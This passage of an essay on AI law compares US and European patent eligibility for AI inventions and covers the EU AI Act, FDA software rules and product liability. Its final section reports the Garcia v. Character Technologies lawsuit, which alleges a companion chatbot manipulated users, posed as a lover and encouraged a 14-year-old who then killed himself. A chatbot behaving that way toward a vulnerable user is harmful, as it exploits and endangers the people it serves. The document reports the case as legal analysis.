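The phone alone makes claim 14 an invention under the European hardware test. At the filtering step, an examiner could describe the claim's technical character as measuring the gap between a tooth and an aligner from a photo. Most of the features the American court gave no weight to would then count.

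| Part of claim 14 | Federal Circuit | Likely European result |
|---|---|---|
| A phone photographs the aligner in the patient's mouth | Collecting information | Counts, because it is part of a physical measurement |
| A neural network estimates the gap | Analysing information with a generic tool | Counts, because it produces the measurement |
| Training uses more than 1,000 labelled images | A normal part of machine learning | Counts if it contributes to an accurate measurement |
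| The patient takes the photo more than a week into treatment | Not discussed | Probably filtered out as a choice about the treatment schedule |

Passing the filter would not guarantee a patent. Orthodontists already judged these gaps, and the patent lists standard networks for analysing images, so an examiner could well find it obvious to combine the two. But evidence that nobody in orthodontics was using deep learning this way, which was irrelevant under *Alice*, would now be relevant. Tests showing that a network trained as the claim requires measures gaps better than earlier methods would also be relevant. The applicant might also have to reword the claim to avoid the European bar on diagnostic methods practised on the body.

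The two systems could therefore refuse the same patent on different grounds, or Europe could grant a patent that an American court would invalidate. Obviousness is also at issue in the United States. The USPTO's appeal board found all the claims of a related Dental Monitoring patent obvious, but the Federal Circuit vacated that decision, as reported in ip fray's *Dental AI patent still has teeth after Federal Circuit vacates decision*.

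DeepMind's claim could instead succeed in the United States and fail in Europe. It covers training on any two tasks without specifying either, which was no obstacle at the USPTO. But in T 702/20, a European appeal board refused Mitsubishi's sparse network largely because the claim gave it no technical task. DeepMind could answer that its claim requires the network to keep performing the first task, so the saving in storage is real.

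### Why a better model counts for more than a useful application

American courts treat a computer as technology, so a better way of running or training one is a technological advance whatever people use it for. A useful application of an ordinary model still needs some further advance, even if the field is new. Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied* advises healthcare companies to look for AI that "changes how the computer learns, not just what it learns".

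Pre-emption gives this ordering some support. A patent on training any standard network to check aligners would block every competitor from using a network for that task, however they built it, even though the patentee had taught them little beyond the idea of using one. A patent on one training method would leave other methods open. Early dismissal also spares defendants the cost of a long trial, which matters most to small developers.

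*Diehr* is difficult to fit into this scheme. Its equation was well known, its computer was ordinary, and the benefit was better rubber. Diehr would have lost if the justices had required an improvement to the mathematics or the computer. The Federal Circuit has not quite imposed that requirement. In the dental case, it rejected the alleged advance in orthodontics because the patent claim did not require one, and it left open whether a real advance would have counted. But in *Recentive*, it stated the rule in terms of improvements to the model.

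The ordering is also odd as a test of abstractness. DeepMind's method adjusts numbers in a network that could be used for any task, while Dental Monitoring's involves physical objects, including a phone and a piece of plastic, and a patient's mouth. The courts seem to want an explanation of *how* the inventor got the result, and an improved model is one way to provide it. This approach makes sense for Recentive's patents, which offered no such explanation, but it works less well where the hard part is collecting and labelling the right data, since the courts regard even carefully chosen training data as routine.

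Companies whose main achievement is their data may respond to *Recentive* by keeping that data secret. Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications*, expect the decision to push businesses toward secrecy. The public then learns nothing from the invention, whereas a patent would at least have required a description. Testing obviousness and disclosure, as Squires prefers, seems the better way to deal with thin applications, because these tests directly address what was new and what the inventor explained. However, this approach takes longer and costs more.

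### The three example systems

A claim to recording a heartbeat, classifying it with a standard network and sounding an alarm looks much like the dental claim, since cardiologists have long read ECGs by eye. Recent cases are discouraging for such a claim. A patent on measuring heart rate during exercise failed as abstract, and the Supreme Court refused to review the case (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Cert Bid Challenging Federal Circuit Abstract Patent Affirmance*, 2026). In October 2026 the Federal Circuit also rejected claims to treating patients using remote devices (Esfandiari, *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Dismissal Over Method for Treating Patients*, 2026).

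The detector's maker has a better precedent in *CardioNet v. InfoBionic* (2020). There the Federal Circuit upheld claims to a monitor that detects a dangerous rhythm from variation in the timing of beats, while taking account of beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. The court considered this an improved monitor, not merely a computer doing a doctor's job. The maker should therefore claim its particular technique. If it has found a new way to train the network on wrist-sensor data without making it less accurate on chest-sensor data, it can also rely on *Desjardins*. A claim in which the detector triggers a defibrillator would be closer to *Diehr*, though a court could still object if every element of the claim was conventional. A patent claim by the insurer on using the detector to set premiums would almost certainly fail, because pricing risk is an old commercial practice.

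A claim to recommending music resembles the claims in *Recentive*, and people recommended songs to one another long before computers did. The developers' best argument is their training method, which an examiner following *Desjardins* might accept as an improvement in how the model learns. The Federal Circuit could answer that the method only produces better recommendations, and that all training adjusts a network towards a target.

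The companion chatbot's personality is also unlikely to qualify for a patent. A claim to a program that comforts lonely people describes a result, and adding a system prompt to a standard language model does not change how the model works. In February 2026, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling against a machine learning patent asserted over Amazon's Echo voice devices. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Keeps Defense Win in AI Patent Case at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that the trial judge had found the patent described a desired result rather than a specific solution. A claim to a new method of compressing the chatbot's weights would be much less likely to be rejected as abstract, provided it sets out how the method works.

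## Deciding whether product safety law applies

The maker of the heartbeat detector helps its European patent application by stating that the device finds irregular heartbeats. The same statement in the instructions for use brings the product under safety law, because it gives the product a medical purpose. The maker then has to show that the detector is safe before selling it, and in the European Union (EU) the detector will eventually have to meet the AI Act's requirements as well.

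### What the AI Act counts as an AI system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from the definition in Article 3(1) of the Act. An AI system is "machine-based", works with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, "that can influence ...". It may adapt after release but does not have to, so a network with frozen weights qualifies.

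All three example systems fit this definition. The detector can set off an alarm beside a bed, while the recommender and the chatbot change what appears on a screen. A network fits when it is running, on any hardware, but not as a weights file alone. A safety regulator therefore doesn't need to decide whether a network is abstract, a question that took the British courts several years.

The definition is only partly functional, because the word "infers" refers to how a system works. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. A heart monitor with hand-written rules therefore falls outside the Act, even if it warns the same patients as one with a neural network, but it is still a medical device.

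The Commission's separate 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude some simple methods that do not go beyond basic data processing, and they mention logistic regression in the context of mathematical optimisation. A single neuron with a sigmoid curve performs the same calculation as logistic regression, so the seller of a one-neuron detector might argue that the Act does not cover it. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the maker of a network with many layers could not use this argument.

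### Two routes to high-risk status

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems fall on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as shown by the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.

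An AI system can be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as identifying people from their faces, marking students and pricing health insurance, or under Annex I, which lists existing EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is itself one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third party to assess the product. The third party is usually a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products.

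A component can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving fuel is not a safety purpose, but if a fault in the system could produce carbon monoxide, the system is a safety component. A system that only learns when to switch the heating on is not, because a fault would mean a cold room or a larger bill. The provider can largely control the result of the purpose test, because it writes the documents that state the purpose, but it has less control over the failure test, which depends on the product's design and how it can fail.

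In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Until then, the heartbeat detector must satisfy medical device law but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

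### The Snitem case and the heartbeat detector

In *Snitem* (C-329/16), decided in December 2017, the EU's Court of Justice considered when software is a medical device. France required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, challenged the requirement together with Philips, which sold software for intensive care units. The Philips software used a patient's own data to warn doctors of drug interactions, unsuitable drugs and excessive doses. If the software was a medical device and carried the European CE mark, France could not demand a second approval.

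The French court that referred the case asked whether software had to act in or on the human body itself to qualify as a medical device, and the Court of Justice held that it did not. The manufacturer had to intend the software for a medical purpose, and checking a particular patient's data to help a doctor prescribe safely was such a purpose. Software that only stores or transmits medical records would not qualify. The Court of Justice added that when a program combines medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the CE mark.

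*Snitem* therefore illustrates the functional framing. The court classified the software by what the manufacturer meant doctors to do with the information it displayed, even though that information was its only direct output and the software could have been described as a set of instructions for comparing numbers. Five years earlier, in *Brain Products* (C-219/11), the same court had applied the principle to exclude products, holding that a device for recording the brain's electrical activity is not a medical device unless its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

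The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive at issue in *Snitem*, keeps this approach. Software that provides information for diagnosis generally falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and a notified body must assess it. A heartbeat detector sold for diagnosis therefore needs third-party assessment as a medical device, so it will be high-risk under the AI Act.

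Suppose the maker puts the same weights into a wristband that estimates how hard the wearer has trained. The regulation excludes software intended for lifestyle and well-being, so the wristband is not a medical device. If it is connected, it is radio equipment, which is listed in Annex I of the AI Act. But the network is not a safety component if a wrong estimate only spoils a training plan. The network can still recognise an irregular heartbeat. If an update adds a screen that warns the wearer of a possible heart rhythm disorder, that feature has a medical purpose, and under *Snitem* the module behind it needs approval even though the weights have not changed.

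### The American exemption for clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended for diagnosing or treating disease. Congress exempted some software for doctors in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a device such as an ECG recorder.
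2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The heartbeat detector fails the first condition because an ECG is a signal. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) quotes this condition from the statute. The detector remains a device even if a cardiologist checks every alarm. A version for patients would also fail the third condition. A summary by CITI Program, a research training provider, describes software for patients and caregivers as generally "device territory".

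The Philips software in *Snitem* might have escaped American device regulation because it worked from records and drug information and advised doctors, who could look up a drug interaction for themselves. In that case, the EU and the United States would treat the program differently even though both consider its purpose medical. Besides the software's purpose, the American exemption depends on who uses it and how it works, including what kind of data it takes in and whether a professional can check its reasoning.

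The fourth condition is especially hard for neural networks to meet. Seeing the eight billion weights of a language model would not help a doctor judge its advice. A developer would have to provide something a doctor can examine, such as the guideline behind a recommendation and the patient data that triggered it.

The FDA revised this guidance and its guidance on low-risk wellness products on the same day, 6 January 2026. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the agency's commissioner presented both as a way to promote innovation in AI, although neither mentions AI specifically. The FDA also skipped the usual public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger found surprising given how much had changed. The wellness guidance matters more for the wristband. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* notes that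 the FDA has kept its hands-off policy towards low-risk wellness products. That policy could cover the training wristband but not the version that warns of a rhythm disorder.

### The insurer, the recommender and the chatbot

Suppose an insurer buys the training wristband's software and uses it to set health insurance premiums. Annex III covers this use, so the new purpose makes the software high-risk and the insurer takes on the provider's duties. The original maker is no longer the provider of that particular system. It normally still has to hand over documentation and explain known weaknesses, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Under the Act, the insurer's purpose counts as an intended purpose, so there is no need to settle the philosophers' question of whether pricing has become part of what the detector is for.

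The music recommender is easy to classify. The European Commission lists a music recommender in a connected toy as an example of a system that is not a safety component, because a fault in it would not endanger anyone. A recommender in an ordinary music app is not part of a regulated product, and choosing songs is not on the Annex III list.

The companion chatbot is harder to classify. Companionship is not an Annex III use either, though a version that recognises emotions from the user's voice or face could fall under the entry on emotion recognition. A version offered as a treatment for depression would be a medical device, and probably high-risk for the same reasons as the detector. An ordinary text companion mainly has to meet transparency duties. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) explains that these duties started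 to apply on 2 August 2026 and are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI.

The result can change if the company puts the chatbot inside a doll. The draft guidelines count serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so the doll's chatbot could be a safety component if its failure might seriously disturb a child. It would then be high-risk if toy safety law required third-party assessment of the doll. The failure test would not cover the same chatbot on a phone, because the test applies only to components of regulated products or of other AI systems. This difference is hard to justify by risk alone, since a lonely adult may rely on a phone companion far more than a child relies on a doll.

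### From assessment to withdrawal

A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For the heartbeat detector, the notified body will check these as part of the medical device assessment. The insurer would assess its own pricing system, as providers do for most Annex III uses. A system that passes receives the CE mark.

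The provider must then monitor how the system performs in use and report serious incidents. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. If the detector stops meeting the requirements, the provider must correct it, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. A regulator can order these steps if the provider does not take them.

National market surveillance authorities do most of this enforcement. The July amendments make the EU's AI Office solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer, except those related to Annex I products and a few other groups. A companion chatbot's regulator could therefore depend on whether its maker trained the underlying model or licensed it.

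### When an update makes a new system

Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system goes on sale is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the system's first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the modified system should count as a new AI system and undergo a new assessment.

Philosophers have long asked when a changed thing is still the same thing. If artifacts are the same only when they have the same parts, replacing a wheel produces a new car. In 2009, Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas proposed a more permissive test called "function+". As Ferrario explains it, the test compares an artifact's function, its operational principle (how its parts work together to perform the function) and its normal configuration (the arrangement engineers generally agree on). An aeroplane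 and a rocket can both belong to the kind "flying artifacts", but they are not the same artifact because they fly by different principles.

Ferrario found that AI systems do not fit this neatly, because people expect different things of them in different settings and they often have no agreed standard design. His 2025 theory therefore replaces the operational principle with a "trustworthiness profile", a set of commitments such as keeping accuracy above 90 percent or limiting errors for each age group. A "trustworthiness level" measures how well the system meets these commitments. Under this theory, an AI system remains the same over time only if its technical function, profile and level all stay the same.

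*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies the theory to a hospital's triage system, which sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease breaks out and mainly affects older people, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and adds explanations of the form "this patient would have had high priority if ten years older". The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but doctors notice that different patients now get explanations that are of no use to their families. The provider says it is the same system, but many doctors disagree.

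| Change | Ferrario's theory | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight retraining | The same system only if the commitments allowed for retraining and the level held | Not substantial if the first assessment planned for it; otherwise it depends on the effect on compliance |
| Constraints on age differences | A new system, unless the commitments already provided for them | Probably substantial if unplanned, because they change which patients get priority |
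| New explanations | A new system, unless the commitments already provided for them | Depends on whether doctors can still interpret the output properly |
| Changes by the hospital's engineers | The same test, whoever makes the change | If substantial, the hospital takes on the provider's duties |

Stable accuracy does not settle the dispute under either approach. The provider could have avoided much of it by describing the retraining in the first assessment, with limits on the data and on acceptable results. In the United States, the FDA can similarly approve a plan for future changes along with the device. But nobody could have described every response to an outbreak in advance, and Ferrario considers it unrealistic to expect providers to anticipate all permissible changes.

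### Does every change in accuracy make a new system?

Requiring equal trustworthiness levels would seem far too strict if the level were the detector's exact accuracy, because a fall from 94.0 to 93.9 percent would create a new system. Ferrario instead divides the scale into steps. In his simplest example, the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 percent, 0.5 if it is at least 70 percent but below 90, and 0 if it is lower. A detector whose accuracy falls from 94 to 91 percent stays at level 1 and remains the same system.

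The steps make the boundaries very important, however. A fall from 90 to 89 percent makes a new system, while a fall from 89 to 71 percent does not. Ferrario insists on equal levels because if one version is the same system as a second, and the second is the same as a third, then the first and third must also be the same. A rule that treated two versions as the same whenever their accuracy differed by no more than two points would break this principle. If three successive versions scored 94, 92.5 and 91 percent, the first would be the same as the second and the second the same as the third, but the first and third would be different.

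A regulator can compare each new version with the one it assessed, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. It does not need a relation that works like identity to do this. The Act's definition already suggests using the original assessment as the baseline, but it gives no figure for how much performance may change. Ferrario's steps would be useful here if a maker declared them in advance, for example by promising a reassessment if the detector caught fewer than 93 percent of irregular beats.

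His proposal to combine all the commitments into one score is riskier. Suppose the score is the average of accuracy and a rating for clear explanations. A detector with 95 percent accuracy and a clarity rating of 75 scores 85. If accuracy falls to 80 percent and clarity rises to 90, it still scores 85, although it makes four times as many mistakes. A system must meet each of the AI Act's requirements, so better explanations could not make up for the lost accuracy.

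The theory also departs from the law when performance falls without anyone changing the system. If a hospital's patients change and the frozen detector's performance drops a step, it is no longer the same system under Ferrario's theory. Under the Act, the detector has not been modified, and the provider's duty to monitor and correct the product applies instead. The legal answer is more sensible because it keeps the provider responsible for the product it sold.

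Ferrario also argues that the Act has no test for when two high-risk systems on sale at the same time are the same. The triage provider has licensed its system to 12 institutions, and if one copy fails, regulators need to know whether the findings apply to the others. The July amendments supply a limited test. If a maker lawfully sells one unit before the high-risk duties begin, later units of the same "type and model" can also remain exempt, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a company could sell its first heart monitor in July 2028 and another 10,000 after the deadline without meeting the new requirements. The European Union did not explain how to tell whether two networks with different weights are the same model in this sense.

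### When a provider disclaims the purpose

Because the intended purpose affects which rules apply, a provider has an incentive to disclaim uses that would bring its system under stricter ones. The companion chatbot's terms of service might say "not for mental health treatment" while its advertisements show a user recovering from depression. The European Commission says in its draft that such a disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples, presentation or positioning promote the use. A provider that offers a system for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, also counts as intending those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable.

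The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark. American regulators look beyond disclaimers too. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a wellness product can attract FDA oversight if its labelling, claims or function suggest clinical use. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, a wristband company that had presented its blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature. The agency said that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Its 2026 wellness guidance is more lenient about some of these wearables, so a policy change can alter whether the same feature falls under FDA oversight.

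To detect a purpose that the developer disclaims, a regulator can compare the terms of service with advertisements, app store descriptions and the examples the product shows to new users. It can also examine the design. A chatbot that asks users to complete a standard depression questionnaire, tracks their scores and suggests exercises is hard to explain as only a companion. Internal documents may be more revealing, for example if they show that the developer retrained the model to lower those scores. In that case, the developer selected the system for a therapeutic effect, whatever its terms say. EU authorities can demand technical documentation and, under certain conditions, access to training data and source code.

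The question is harder when the provider is sincere. Suppose the company never mentions mental health, builds no therapeutic features and tells people to see a doctor, but thousands of users treat the chatbot as a therapist anyway. The Act would normally classify this as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. On some of the philosophical theories, this shared practice could make therapy part of what the chatbot is for. The Act gives more weight to the provider's choices, which lets a company know its duties before its first sale but leaves a widespread use outside the high-risk rules.

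A recent EU rule closes this kind of gap. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies if making such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design makes it a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A disclaimer does not help a provider under the second test. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for chatbots that people foreseeably use as therapists, requiring safeguards such as referring a suicidal user to human help. They would have to define therapy carefully, because nearly every chatbot will sometimes comfort someone who is upset.

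## Deciding whether liability for defective products applies

A product can pass every safety check and still hurt someone. Suppose an approved heartbeat detector misses a dangerous rhythm, nobody comes to help, and the patient suffers brain damage. The family could sue the maker for negligence, but they would have to prove the maker was careless, and most of the evidence is in the maker's training data and test records.

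Under strict liability, injured people don't have to prove fault, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Since fault no longer limits who pays, the law limits strict liability to defective products. A knife maker therefore doesn't have to pay for every cut finger, and people who provide advice or services normally pay only if they were at fault. An AI system that gives advice is hard to classify because it is a manufactured thing whose output is information.

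### A mushroom guide, a flight chart and a newspaper tip

In 1988, two Americans used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms they could safely eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had distributed the book but had not written or edited it. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991).

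Sneed reasoned that a book's paper and print can be a product, but its ideas and expression cannot. He feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for injuries that were not their fault. The plaintiffs suggested applying strict liability only to instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed thought judges could not draw that line because so many ideas are about what to do. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books.

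The plaintiffs' best argument was that several courts had held that the charts pilots use to navigate and land are products. One of those cases concerned a chart that left out the highest land near a landing site. A chart, like a mushroom guide, is printed information about the natural world. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool, much like a compass, whereas the guide was like a book about how to use a compass. A compass can be defective even if it doesn't injure its owner directly, because it can malfunction and lead them over a cliff. Sneed suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be treated like a compass.

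Charts and guides are both made of paper, so physical form cannot distinguish them. Sneed described the chart by its function and the guide by its content. But the mushroom hunters also used their guide as an instrument when they compared what they had picked with its descriptions, so the distinction is a little unfair to them. It works better for a heartbeat detector, which is plainly closer to a compass than to a book. People can use a chatbot as an instrument, to get a drug dose, or for its content, to have a conversation about grief.

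The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) concerned an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A product is defective because of its own characteristics, such as its presentation and use, and the advice concerned neither. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only the medium. The reader could still sue under other rules, such as those on fault.

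The two courts reached similar results for different reasons. Sneed relied on the value of sharing ideas, while the European court asked whether the faulty information concerned the product itself. Under the European court's reasoning, a dangerous mistake in a drill's manual can make the drill defective, because the manual explains how to use the drill.

### Software as a product in the European Union

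Both cases arose under rules written with physical goods in mind. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, explicitly includes software in its definition of a product, whether the software is stored on a device, reached through the cloud or supplied as a subscription. AI systems are included, and their providers count as manufacturers. A European judge, like a safety regulator, therefore does not need to decide whether a neural network is abstract.

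Information is still not a product. The directive's introductory recitals exclude the content of media files and e-books, and "mere source code". But a digital manufacturing file, such as a design for 3D printing a chair, is a product because it contains the "functional information" a machine needs to make the object. An e-book about building chairs is not a product, even if it contains the same measurements as the design.

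The directive does not mention weights files, which fall somewhere between these examples. A weights file determines what a machine does, as a manufacturing file does, but like source code it does nothing until someone runs it. A court would probably treat the weights as software, or at least as a component once a company has built them into a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, which could protect a university that publishes weights for anyone to use. A company that put the university's weights into a heart monitor would still be liable for their defects.

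The directive also limits which harms count. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not count by themselves, although other laws may cover them.

### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Judges apply the expectations of the public at large, not those of the person who was hurt. They consider how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, the needs of its intended users, the effect of other products connected to it, and any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. If a product exists to prevent harm, like a smoke alarm, they also consider whether it failed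 to do so.

Expected use includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But a product is not defective merely because it works poorly, or because a better one exists. Applying this test does not require deciding whether software itself can malfunction, which philosophers dispute. If a heart monitor was unsafe, its maker is liable whether the cause was the model's weights, the sensor or the way the two worked together.

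Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and it has control as long as it is able to supply updates. The directive does not require updates, but a manufacturer that leaves a known security flaw unfixed may have to pay for the resulting damage. If a user neglects to install an update, a court may reduce the compensation.

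A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, including through learning, remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. As under the AI Act, a substantial change makes a new product, whether the change comes from an update or from continued learning. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on sale. For a detector sold in January 2027, they would expire in January 2037, but a substantial update in March 2030 would extend the deadline to March 2040. A minor update would not change the deadline.

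A maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence could matter a great deal for neural networks. But a company that never tested its detector on wrist sensors could not use it, because a test would have revealed the problem.

### Proving a defect inside a neural network

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in an easily understandable form. The directive also adds several presumptions, which the maker can try to rebut.

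| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely, or both |

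The last presumption is the most important for AI. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity that may make proof excessively difficult, and the claimant does not have to explain how the network works.

A single missed alarm may prove little, because a detector that catches 95 of every 100 irregular beats, as its maker promised, will miss five even when nothing is wrong. But if the maker's records show that an update reduced the number it catches to 80, the detector now misses 20. If those 20 include the five that the old version missed, the update caused the other 15, so there is a 75 percent chance that the old version would have caught the beat the patient's alarm missed. The family can use this to argue that the update probably caused the injury, without knowing which weights changed or why.

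### Which countries have met the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The original text applied the new rules to products sold after that date and the old rules to products sold before it, so neither covered products sold on the day itself. A correction now applies the new rules to products sold after 8 December 2026.

By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's government had consulted on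 a draft but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a state misses the deadline, injured people would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek damages from the state for the delay.

The national laws will differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland makes companies liable even for undiscoverable defects, as the directive permits. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption, though the directive may not permit this.

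The European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI and fault, to help people whose claims fall outside product liability, but withdrew it in 2025. Incidents involving AI agents have revived the idea. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who should answer for harm that a system causes during testing, before anyone sells it. Under the product directive, a maker has a defence if it has neither sold the system nor put it into service. European lawmakers disagree about bringing the proposal back, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission president's own allies are divided.

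### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The United States has no equivalent directive. Product liability is mostly state law, and judges have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The best-known decision concerns Character.AI, an app where people talk with AI characters.

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mental health then declined severely, according to the complaint described in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* says that his therapist did not know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. His parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a character named Daenerys whether she wanted him to come home to her. She said yes, and moments later he killed himself.

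His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in 2024. She alleged that the company had designed the app to manipulate users, with characters that posed as real people and even as lovers. The company argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia replied that the app was a parrot that predicted responses without understanding them, and that constitutional protection belongs to expressions of human will.

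On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Some of Garcia's complaints were about what the characters had said about sex and suicide, but Conway said that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages and to give users more control over indecent content, according to Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. The claim against Google as the maker of a component also survived.

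Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025) accurately described this as a rejection "at least for now".

Both rulings came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided those questions and no appeal court reviewed the rulings. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought these lawsuits might overwhelm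 the AI industry.

### Can a judge assess the design apart from the words?

The defence argues that a companion chatbot gives users conversation rather than an object, so any harm comes through ideas, as it did with the mushroom guide. On this view, a missing age check does not hurt anyone by itself, and a complaint about it is really a complaint about what the chatbot said afterwards. Conway's reasoning may also go too far, since a bookshop that sells to children without checking their age could expose them to something harmful, and nobody would call the bookshop a defective product.

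A developer makes many design decisions before any particular conversation, including who can open an account, how long a session can last, what the chatbot remembers and when it refers a user to human help. Garcia (2025), testifying in the US Senate, criticised a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". A judge can ask whether a memory of that kind is reasonably safe for a 14-year-old without objecting to any opinion the chatbot expressed. The injury then happens through words, but that is no more decisive than it was for the compass, which injures its owner only by giving a wrong direction.

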